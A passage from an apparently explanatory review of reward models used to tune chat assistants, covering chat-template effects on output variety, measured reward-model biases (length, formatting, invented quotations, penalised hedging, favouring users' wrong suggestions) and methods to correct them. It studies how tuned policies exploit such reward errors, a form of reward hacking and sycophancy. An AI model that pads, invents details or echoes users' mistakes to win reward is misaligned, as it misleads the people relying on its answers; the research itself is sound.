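The format of a prompt can also reduce the variety of a model's outputs. Chat assistants normally receive requests in a template, with special markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same requests with and without their templates. Across nine tasks, outputs were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When the team asked one model for a random news item 1,024 times, the stories covered sport, health, politics and other subjects without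 the template, but most were about science with it.

Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones, or with just the words "user" and "assistant", still left the outputs less varied than a plain request did, so the special markers were not the only cause. Yun and colleagues suggest that any sign of a chat can trigger the habits that a model learned from chats in training. This explanation fits the finding that, with the template, the models' next-word probabilities were concentrated on fewer words early in a response.

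One of the five models, Tülu 3 8B SFT, had received only supervised training, and its answers also became less varied when the template was used. On a set of short stories, for example, its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.56 to 0.39. Preference training therefore can't be the only cause. Supervised training doesn't always reduce variety, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models were more varied than the data they were meant to match and others less varied, and that fine-tuning could bring both kinds closer to the data.

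When a base model receives plain text and a tuned model receives a chat template, some of the difference between their outputs may come from the prompt. The template probably doesn't explain all of the difference. On all six tasks where Yun and colleagues measured variety of meaning, the supervised Tülu model gave more varied answers with its template than Llama 3 8B Instruct did without one. Llama 3 8B Instruct had also been through preference training, which could explain the gap, but the two models' other training data differed too. The Reddit experiments are a cleaner test because the tuned summarisers started from the supervised ones and summarised the same kind of posts.

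## What do reward models actually measure?

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblins to a reward that scored them highly, but didn't explain why the reward did so. There are four possible explanations whenever a feature becomes more common during tuning. Raters may want the feature. They may not particularly like it but treat it as a sign of quality, as a hurried rater might treat length. The reward model may overvalue it even though raters don't. Or the reward model may score ordinary replies accurately but be unreliable on the replies the policy has started to write, which are unlike any in the preference data.

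More than one answer can be true, and each calls for a different response. Developers might leave a feature alone if people really want it, but give raters more time if they are using it as a shortcut. Better preference data could correct the reward model's errors on ordinary replies, and tuning the policy less could keep it from producing replies unlike those the reward model was trained on.

### Testing the four explanations

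Ordinary preference data can't separate these explanations, because the two replies in a pair differ in many ways. Researchers can instead show people and the reward model pairs that differ in only one feature, much as OpenAI did in 2020 and Bharadwaj and colleagues did later.

| Explanation | Result that would single it out |
|---|---|
| Raters want the feature | People choose the version with it even after checking that the content is the same |
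| Raters treat it as a sign of quality | People choose it when hurried, but not after checking the content |
| The reward model overvalues it | On ordinary replies, the reward model favours it more than people do |
| The policy has moved beyond the training data | People and the reward model agree about the baseline's replies but not about the tuned policy's |

An invented assistant ends 10% of its replies with a recap, a sentence that repeats the main point. After tuning, recaps are much more common. To find out why, researchers add a recap to 1,000 of the baseline's replies and compare the versions with and without it. The difference between two replies' reward-model scores is the predicted log-odds that people prefer the first to the second, so people's actual choices can be converted to log-odds and put on the same scale. The last column uses the earlier formula, with β at 0.1, to show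 how common recaps would become if tuning gave them each row's bonus.

| Judge | Chance of choosing the recap | Bonus for a recap | Replies with a recap after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters with ten minutes per pair | 52% | 0.08 | 20% |
| Raters with one minute per pair | 56% | 0.24 | 55% |
| Reward model | 60% | 0.40 | 86% |

Raters' actual preference for recaps accounts for 0.08 of the bonus that the reward model gives recaps. Another 0.16 comes from hurried raters who take a recap as a sign of care, and another 0.16 comes from the reward model's error.

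Now suppose the tuned policy's recaps have grown into whole paragraphs, longer than any in the preference data. The researchers repeat the test on the tuned policy's replies. The reward model still adds 0.40 for a recap, but careful raters choose the version with a recap only 30% of the time, which is equivalent to a penalty of 0.85. Most of the disagreement between the reward model and the raters now comes from long recaps that the reward model never learned to score.

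The hardest part of this test is arranging to have both careful and hurried raters. Hosking and colleagues came close to this when they compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own. Showing the two versions to different raters would also help, because someone who sees both side by side can tell that nothing else has changed.

### Searching for biases automatically

Matched pairs can test only the features that somebody thinks of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models suggest the features. One model reads several replies to a prompt along with their scores and proposes features that the higher-scoring replies share. Another rewrites replies to add or remove each feature, with as few other changes as possible. The team then calculates two numbers:

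reward-model bias = average of ( score with the feature − score without it )

judge's win rate = share of pairs in which a judge picks the version with the feature

A feature counts as a bias if the first number is above 0 and the second is below 50%. A language model then proposes variations on the most promising features, and the cycle repeats. For the final tests, the team used rewriting models from three companies to reduce the chance that one model's habits explained the result.

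The team searched for biases in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led a widely used ranking of reward models at the time. The search covered 20 topics and found 17 candidate biases, 10 of which replicated on new prompts.

The strangest preference the search found was for three spaces between words in answers to questions about politics. One of the sampled replies contained a typing error, which led the search to spelling mistakes, then repeated words and finally extra spaces. The reward model scored replies with spelling mistakes or repeated words lower, but in that round of the search it scored triple-spaced replies 0.41 higher on average. The judge picked the triple-spaced replies only 3% of the time. Preference data probably contains very few such replies, so the higher score looks like an error on unfamiliar text. Wang and colleagues point out that a tuned model may never learn a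 habit so far from how it already writes.

Invented details are a more practical problem, because language models already produce them. For questions about events that never happened, the search found that the reward model gave higher scores to replies with a quotation attributed to a named official. The team then tested a more general feature, and found that adding false but plausible details about the event raised the score by 2.52. That corresponds to a predicted 93% chance of beating the version without them, but the judge picked the version with invented details only 16% of the time.

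The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so each of these biases is, strictly speaking, a disagreement between two models. Few people would want triple spaces or invented quotations, but other biases are more debatable, such as a checklist for reporting unethical behaviour. The search also used artificial prompts and tested only one reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a similar search on an older reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, whose candidate biases included redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

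Wang and colleagues also tested common kinds of formatting. Adding a list changed the score by only 0.02 on average across a broad mix of prompts, but raised it by 2.30 on requests for a how-to guide. Numbered lists often suit instructions, so this reward model had learned something about when a list is useful. Emoji lowered the score by 2.20 on the broad mix and by 1.48 on the how-to requests.

### Benchmarks that set style against correctness

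Another way to examine a reward model is to check whether it scores a correct reply above a more elaborate wrong one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has about 1,300 prompts, each with a good and a bad reply. In chat, mathematics and programming, the bad reply contains a mistake. In safety, it either gives harmful help or refuses a harmless request. GPT-4o produced a concise version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed formatted version of every reply.

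Pairing each version of the good reply with each version of the bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The good reply has the more elaborate style in the three easy comparisons, the styles match in the three normal ones, and the bad reply is more elaborate in the three hard ones. A reward model that rewarded only elaborate style would score 100% on the easy comparisons, 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones. One that ignored style would score the same on all three types.

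| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT-GSHF-v0 | 88.4% | 66.5% | 33.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork's model had the best average score of the nearly 40 the team tested. Its normal score is 1.1 on a log-odds scale. A helpful difference in style adds 1.0 and an unhelpful one subtracts 1.2, so style affected its choices about as much as correctness did. SOLAR did better when the bad reply was the elaborate one, so not every model prefers elaborate replies. These scores are from 2024, and Skywork has since released a second generation of reward models.

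A reward model can have a low hard score even if it gives only a small bonus for style. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one reward model gave 4.48 to a sentence that correctly said Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which is wrong, lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised it to 4.66. This small increase was enough to put the wrong sentence above the correct one because the mistake had lowered the score by only 0.01. Skywork's hard scores were lowest in mathematics (28.4%) and programming (30.7%), where mistakes are difficult to spot.

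RM-Bench also doesn't report how people score on it. Hurried raters might choose the elaborate wrong replies too, in which case the reward model would accurately reflect their preferences. *BiasReducer* (2026) introduces a test in which the reward model must predict real votes. The test consists of 1,000 pairs from Arena in which the voter rejected a reply that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. However, choosing pairs this way also selects some careless votes, so even a perfect reward model would get some of them wrong.

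Benchmarks can also contain shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) automatically searched for them in RewardBench 2, the benchmark on which Skywork's newer model ranked first. In the part that tests whether replies stay on the subject, nine of the ten strongest clues to the answer were features such as length and formatting rather than particular words. In the part on factual accuracy, the main clue was headings. A reward model could therefore gain points on these tests without judging relevance or accuracy.

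Some evidence suggests that benchmark results carry over to tuned models. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models trained on different preference datasets with the policies tuned on them. Policies whose reward models had higher hard scores on chat lost less when an evaluation adjusted for style. Across other tasks, the correlation between reward-model and policy performance was 0.55, but with so few reward models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

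### Which biases persist in current reward models?

*One Bias After Another* reports tests of five reward models. Four were recent: three from Skywork's second generation and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth was older and based on a network called DeBERTa. Most of the tests used questions with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense.

To test the effect of length, the researchers compared an incorrect solution to school mathematics problems with two correct ones, one concise (about 171 words) and one padded (about 477). DeBERTa hardly distinguished the concise correct solution from the incorrect one, but it usually scored the padded correct solution higher than the incorrect one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were less likely to score the correct solution above the incorrect one when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected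 training data to discourage wordiness, and apparently overcorrected.

Yet the same newer models' scores still rise with length across ordinary replies, as the correlations reported earlier show. Both results can hold because a reward model's measured reliance on a feature can change with the set of outputs used to measure it, as *Reward Bias Substitution* shows formally.

All five reward models penalised uncertainty. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When both answers were wrong, every model usually scored the direct one higher, although a wrong answer with a warning is less misleading. When the correct answer was the hedged one, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. In a related test, the researchers labelled each correct answer as low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the models favoured high confidence on the questions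 they could answer. Even for the best of the five, the correlation between favouring high confidence and being able to answer was only 0.35.

To test for agreement with users, the researchers used only questions that a reward model got right when the user gave no hint. They then had the user suggest an answer and measured how often the reward model favoured it:

| Reward model | Favoured a wrong suggestion | Favoured a right suggestion |
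|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% and 100%. The newer models all distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones, but when a user made a mistake, they still misranked many answers that they had otherwise ranked correctly. Moving the correct answer to a different place in a list also changed the results by 2% to 28%, depending on the model.

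The study's most unusual finding concerns the writing styles of particular language models. The researchers took 4,800 replies to real users' requests and calculated how likely each reply was under ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Good, predictable prose may be likely under all of them, so they used a relative measure:

relative likelihood under model m = log-probability per byte under m − median of the same figure for the other models

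Dividing by bytes makes it possible to compare models that split text into tokens differently. A high value means the reply is more like what model m would write than what the other models would. The researchers then ranked the replies by this measure and by reward, and compared the rankings.

For every reward model, reward rank was correlated with resemblance to a language model. The correlations averaged 0.08 to 0.12 in size and reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for individual language models. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation in reward rank associated with this resemblance, which is about 1% on average and 4% to 16% for the strongest correlations.

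These correlations don't prove that the reward models respond to style itself. A reply may be relatively likely under one model because of its subject, and the calculation pooled replies to different prompts, whose scores aren't strictly comparable. If the effect is real, tuning could make a policy write more like the favoured models, but the researchers didn't tune any policies to test this.

### What does a reward model inherit from its base model?

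A reward model starts as a language model, and some of its preferences may predate its training on human judgements. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten leading reward models built from Llama or Gemma. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer.

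They then looked up the scores of words that psychologists have sorted into two groups. "Agency" words concern individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and "communion" words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. On average, a Gemma-based model's ten best answers included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama-based model's included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

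Christian and colleagues found the same split in the language models themselves, in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma models gave to each word both before and after instruction training. In all 21 pairings of an instruction-trained Llama with an instruction-trained Gemma, "Freedom" was more characteristic of Llama than "Love" was.

To rule out differences in preference data as the cause, the team trained its own reward models from both families on identical data with identical settings. It also varied the source and amount of data, and reported that the difference was "surprisingly durable". Since the same raters' choices led to different scores, the reward model was overvaluing something without any prompting from raters. It is unclear how much this matters for full-length replies, because one-word answers are an unusual test. A preference for "freedom" over "love" may have little effect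 on an explanation of how to store basil.

### What do raters' choices contain?

The preference data itself can show which features raters favoured before any reward model learned from them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They turned each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one reply's list from the other's, and trained a small network to describe the difference using 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. A language model then put each feature into words by reading pairs in which it was strong. Finally, the team estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning when length was held constant:

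| Feature of the reply | Dataset | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Headings, lists and bold | Arena | +19 points |
| Refuses the request | Arena | −31 points |
| Expresses uncertainty or deflects | HH-RLHF, conversations with an assistant | −14 points |
| Asserts definite opinions | PRISM, conversations about contentious topics | −8 points |
| Informal language or slang | Reddit | +7 points |
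| Emphasises sustainability | Community Alignment, conversations about values | −34 points |

Preferences often conflicted between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a reply on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena users liked an informal tone, but PRISM participants didn't. Developers often combine several datasets, so a reward model may learn an average that suits none of the groups whose preferences it was trained on.

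Raters within a dataset also disagreed. In Community Alignment, replies in paragraphs did much worse than those with bullet points, but the team estimates that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. A reward model that gives each reply a single score can't satisfy both groups, and tuning would tend to give everyone bullet points.

The result for sustainability shows how a sensible choice by raters can become an error in the reward model. The examples suggest that raters rejected replies that mentioned sustainability because the prompts had nothing to do with the environment. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could learn from these choices to penalise any mention of sustainability, even in replies to people who asked about it.

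Movva and colleagues stress that these are correlations, so a feature may only accompany something else that raters liked. They also compared the features with explanations that some raters in Community Alignment wrote for their choices. In a sample of these explanations, 60% matched at least one of the features active for that pair, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones. Raters were therefore often aware of what the features describe, but their explanations don't show whether they valued a feature for itself or took it as a sign of quality.

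A reward model can learn only about features that differ between the paired replies in its training data. PRISM's replies came from 21 language models and differed mostly in tone, style and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's replies came from one model instructed to express diverse values, so they differed more in content. The way developers generate replies therefore partly determines how much a reward model learns about style.

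### Shallow cues or real preferences?

One reading of this evidence is that reward models mostly respond to shallow cues. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the best reward model of 2024 did worse than guessing. Current reward models still penalise an honest "I'm not entirely sure", and one strongly favours invented details. On this view, reward models reward features that usually accompany good replies, and the models tuned with them learn to produce those features.

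Reward models may instead capture real preferences with a moderate error, which tuning then enlarges. When two replies matched in style, the same 2024 model chose the better one 75% of the time, whereas a model that relied only on length and formatting would have been right about 50% of the time. OpenAI's 2020 reward models could detect when a summary swapped people's roles. Reward models favour structured replies about as much as people do, and Skywork's newer model favours lists mainly where lists make sense.

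A small study also fits this reading. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten models on HH-RLHF and then gave them four extra measurements of each reply: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt. The models scored below 0.74 from the text alone and up to 0.84 with the measurements, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The measurements should have added little if the models had been relying mainly on such cues before.

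The second reading explains more of the evidence, but only where a reward model can evaluate the content. Skywork's 2024 model averaged 95.7% on RM-Bench's safety prompts, where the bad replies are obviously different from the good ones. It averaged 69.5% on chat, 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on programming. When a reward model scores working and broken programs about the same, even a slight preference for formatting will decide the comparison. Similarly, if a reward model can't detect that an event was made up, it would score a confident account with a quotation as a good answer.

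In the recap example, the reward model's bonus for recaps was only 0.16 higher than that of the hurried raters. This error would hardly affect its accuracy on ordinary pairs, so an accuracy check would suggest that the reward model is a reasonable guide to people's preferences. But the same error raised the share of replies with recaps from 55% to 86%, and someone reading the tuned model's replies would think the reward model rewarded little except recaps.

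Tests on a fixed set of pairs therefore can't show how a tuned model will write. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends that developers who correct a reward model also examine the outputs it leads to, through best-of-N selection or policy tuning, with at least two different starting models. It advises them to track length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness, because a change that looks harmless on the original pairs can alter any of these once a policy is trained to raise the score.

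## Can style be removed from the reward without losing quality?

OpenAI could remove the reward that favoured goblins because it was a separate signal for one personality. The preference for length and layout is harder to remove because the same score also reflects whatever the reward model has learned about accuracy and coverage. Averaging several reward models doesn't separate style from quality, since the models share the bias. Researchers have therefore tried changing the preference data, the reward model, the tuning and how replies are scored.

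### Early attempts to stop outputs growing

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tested seven remedies on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. Three of them changed the data used to train the reward model:

- Balancing discarded pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one, at every size of length difference.
- Augmentation added pairs in which a rejected answer to the question beats a good answer to a different question.
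- Truncation kept about half of the pairs, the ones an earlier reward model had been unsure about.

The table shows how often each reward model picked the preferred answer, followed by the correlation between its scores and length:

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
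| Augmented | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |
| Truncated | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

Balancing the training pairs by length removed the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT but left a reward model that was barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, even though the pairs no longer favoured longer replies. The preferred RLCD replies may have had other traits that go with length, such as offering more suggestions, but the team didn't test this.

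The best result was on Stack, where a policy tuned with the balanced reward model wrote answers of 148 tokens, compared with 257 after standard tuning and 203 before any tuning. Its answers won 57% of comparisons with those from standard tuning. The judges were simulated annotators, which may favour long answers, so a win for much shorter ones is fairly convincing. But the same method won only 44% of comparisons on RLCD.

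Augmentation roughly halved the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT without lowering accuracy, perhaps because length doesn't help identify answers to the wrong question. It also lowered the correlation on RLCD, but the tuned policy's replies grew to 112 tokens, compared with 94 from standard tuning. A weaker correlation on a test set therefore doesn't guarantee shorter outputs.

The other four remedies, which changed the tuning or the scores, were tripling the KL coefficient, omitting long outputs from training, subtracting a length penalty and normalising the scores. On WebGPT, three of these cut the average answer from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, and the shorter answers won 45% to 49% of comparisons against answers from standard tuning. Whenever training worked, outputs were still longer than the baseline's. Omitting long outputs or penalising length often stopped the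 reward from rising.

### Reweighting the preference data

Balancing treats all pairs with the same length difference alike. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, instead estimated how each training pair affected the bias and changed its weight accordingly. They began with a reward model built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and trained on a public dataset from Skywork. To measure bias, they used RM-Bench, in which the correct answer is the more elaborate one in easy comparisons and the plainer one in hard comparisons. The method has four steps:

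1. Sample many slightly altered versions of the trained network that still fit the training data well.
2. Record each version's loss on every training pair and on the easy, normal and hard comparisons.
3. Calculate how the losses vary together, using the formula below.
4. Solve for a set of weights that should improve the hard comparisons and worsen the easy ones, then train a new reward model with those weights.

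effect of a pair = −Cov( loss on the comparisons, loss on the pair − average training loss )

If the versions that fit a certain pair well also do well on hard comparisons, the covariance is positive and the effect is negative, so giving that pair more weight should lower the loss on hard comparisons. A reward model that ignored style would score the same on all three types of comparison, which is why the method aims to do worse on easy ones.

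| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Three targets, one per difficulty | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets, by difficulty and subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, accuracy rose on hard comparisons and fell on easy ones by almost the same amount. Accuracy barely changed when both answers had the same style, so the drop on easy comparisons may not be a loss of quality. A more elaborate style was worth about 1.1 in log-odds before reweighting and between 0.2 and 0.5 afterwards. RewardBench 2 is the more independent check because RM-Bench supplied the targets. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points with three targets and 4.3 with fifteen.

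This approach lets researchers look up which training pairs caused a problem. The three-target version did badly on harmless requests that a model should answer. The team traced this mostly to a small class of pairs, confirmed it by removing them, and then introduced the finer targets. Weights calculated on the 9B model also reduced the bias of 2B and 27B Gemma models, and worked partially on Llama 3.1 8B, so they seem to reflect properties of the data as well as of the 9B model.

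### Giving length its own output

In *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the reward model has two output layers, or heads, instead of the usual one. One head is for quality (Q) and the other for length (L). Training uses their sum to predict which answer raters preferred, and adds two further terms to the loss:

loss = preference loss on (Q + L) + [ |corr(Q, length)| − corr(L, length) ] + overlap between the heads

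The bracketed term is lowest when Q is uncorrelated with length and L is perfectly correlated with it. The last term discourages the heads from relying on the same information in the network. Suppose a long answer beats a short one by 0.3 on Q and 0.5 on L. The reward model predicts the raters' choice from the combined difference of 0.8, but developers discard L before tuning, so the policy gains only 0.3 in reward by writing the longer answer.

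The team trained the reward model on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and rated by volunteers. A rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The overall accuracy hides two opposite changes:

| Answer that raters preferred | One head | Two heads, length discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The longer one | 86.8% | 82.4% |
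| The shorter one | 39.3% | 45.4% |

Raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. These figures imply that the two-headed model picked the longer answer about 73% of the time, down from 78% but still more often than the raters did. The model can do this even though the correlation between its reward and length is near zero, because that correlation is measured across answers to many prompts, whereas a rater or a policy chooses among answers to one prompt.

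Policies tuned on the quality head still did better than policies tuned on an ordinary reward model. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the best results at each output length, and the quality-head policies had the advantage for answers of 210 tokens or more. This held for two reinforcement learning algorithms, even though the ordinary reward model was helped by length penalties and a wider search for good settings. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred those from *ODIN*. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

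### Editing the last layer

*BiasReducer* can correct several biases and doesn't retrain the reward model. It first trains a small network to recognise attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy in the reward model's internal representation of a reply. Matched rewrites, such as a lengthened and a shortened version of one reply, show in which direction each attribute changes. The method then finds the direction C in which the representation varies with an attribute, and removes part of the final layer's weights w along it:

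w′ = w − λ · ( w·C / C·C ) · C

With λ at 1, movement along C has no effect on the edited layer's output. The researchers choose λ for each attribute so that accuracy on held-out preference data doesn't fall by more than a fixed amount. For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly scores vary with them and how much each edit would change the scores. This ranking doesn't require data on which replies people preferred.

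Combining several edits raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on a set of Arena votes in which people preferred the shorter, less formatted reply. Neither test penalises overcorrection, so a reward model that always chose the shorter reply would score 100% on the Arena set.

The results from tuning are therefore more informative. The team tuned two small policies on one of the reward models before and after editing, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies:

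| Policy and reward | Quality, 1 to 10 | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before tuning | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Original reward model | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Edited reward model | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before tuning | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Original reward model | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Edited reward model | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

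Quality was as high or higher with the edited reward model, and replies were shorter and less sycophantic. The experiment used RM-Mistral-7B, one of the most biased of the five reward models, so developers might gain less from editing a model with less bias.

### Rescaling the reward during tuning

A length penalty subtracts from the reward for every token without changing the reward model. The policy can then raise its reward by writing less, even if its answers get no better. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that every penalty strength they tried quickly shortened answers and lowered the task reward.

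Their alternative multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on length. It builds on GRPO, an algorithm that has the policy write a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces the ones with above-average rewards. The rescaled reward is:

new reward = R / ( 1 + α · length / average length in the group )

For chat, the team first converted the reward model's scores into values of R between 0 and 1. With α at 0.33, halving an answer from the group's average length raises its reward by about 0.10 if R is 0.9 but only 0.01 if R is 0.1, so a poor answer gains little by being short. To set α, the team looked for the largest value at which an answer of average length with the group's highest R would almost always keep an above-average reward.

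They tuned Qwen3 models on prompts from Arena, using a second-generation Skywork reward model. These are the results on two chat benchmarks, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before tuning | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| Standard GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Rescaled reward | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
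| Qwen3-8B, before tuning | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Standard GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Rescaled reward | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

For the 8B model, standard training doubled answer length, while the rescaled reward kept it almost constant and gave higher scores on both benchmarks, so most of the extra length was unnecessary for these scores. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter answers also help training because the reward is spread over fewer useless tokens. With α set as high as 1, answers became much shorter and improved less.

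### Correcting biases at scoring time

Developers can also intervene each time a trained reward model scores a reply. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used 500 examples to find neurons whose activity tracks one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They also used these examples to calculate each neuron's median activity. When the model scores a new reply, the method fixes those neurons at their medians, so their activity no longer differs between replies. It changes less than 2% of the network's neurons.

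The researchers compared this with two corrections for length alone. One subtracts 0.001 points per character. The other, locally weighted regression, estimates the average score of replies of about the same length and subtracts it. On RM-Bench, a reward model called FsfairX gave these results:

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| Neurons fixed at their medians | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |
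| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| Locally weighted regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |

Fixing the neurons did not lower accuracy on easy comparisons, mainly because it changed so little. With GRM, a smaller reward model, it raised accuracy on hard comparisons by about two points. The length penalty narrowed the gap between easy and hard comparisons from 39 points to 23. Regression overcorrected, leaving FsfairX 20 points more accurate when the correct answer was the plainer one than when it was not.

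Shinoda and colleagues then used the corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO. With neurons fixed, the tuned models' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval rose by 0.4 to 4.4 points, and their outputs stayed about as long as before. The length penalty had a larger but mixed effect. For Llama 3 8B tuned with GRM's scores, it raised the length-adjusted win rate from 37.5% to 44.5% but lowered the unadjusted rate from 47.5% to 40.2%. Whether the penalty improved this model depends on how much the extra length had improved its answers.

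### Does training move on to another bias?

A correction can succeed on the feature it targets and still make a model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that removing one bias often redirects optimisation towards others, because features such as length, confidence and flattery tend to occur together. The paper classifies corrections by what happens to the tuned policy:

| Change in real quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Other unwanted features change |
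|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

To demonstrate substitution, the researchers tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO. The reward was the score from a recent Skywork reward model minus a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
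| Average tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and any change in sycophancy was not statistically significant. Tuning without the length penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the changes. The paper's explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models score unhedged answers higher.

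The experiment shows that correcting for length can reduce accuracy, but it is less clear that the rise in confidence caused the loss. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. The length penalty was also severe. Cutting 34 tokens reduced the penalty by 2.7 points, enough to raise an answer's predicted chance of winning from 50% to 94%. Some of the accuracy may have been lost to overcorrection, because the policy dropped words that helped it answer.

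The paper also proves that no test on a fixed set of replies can reliably distinguish the four outcomes, even if the testers know every reply's true quality. The proof uses a simple case. Suppose a reward is the sum of a reply's length, flattery and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations, and only accuracy matters. (The labels are illustrative.) If the features follow bell curves and developers remove length from the reward, then:

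change in accuracy = −(correlation of length and accuracy in the baseline's replies) / β

Removing length from the reward lowers accuracy if the correlation between length and accuracy in the baseline's replies is 0.5, and raises it if the correlation is −0.5. The reward model and test replies are the same in both cases, so the test scores are also the same. Replacing accuracy with flattery in the same formula gives the change in flattery.

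Such correlations exist in real outputs. The researchers examined 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Penalising length could therefore encourage models to side with people, although it had no clear effect on sycophancy in the tuning experiment.

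The researchers next re-tested two published corrections on five reward models, using best-of-N selection. One correction, locally weighted regression, cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all replies to AlpacaEval prompts. But best-of-N compares only replies to the same prompt, so its choices depend on the correlation within each prompt. Within AlpacaEval prompts, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter replies after the correction, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original length bias. Within school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer solutions. The correction worsened the AlpacaEval results of two reward models and improved those of two others, and it lowered the accuracy of one reward model's selections in mathematics by 3.6 points.

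The same paper surveys 30 published corrections and finds none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five made quality worse in at least one setting. Twelve improved the tuned outputs, but nobody tracked a stated set of other unwanted features. For the other 13, quality wasn't measured after tuning. None of the 30 papers reports how confident the tuned policy sounded.

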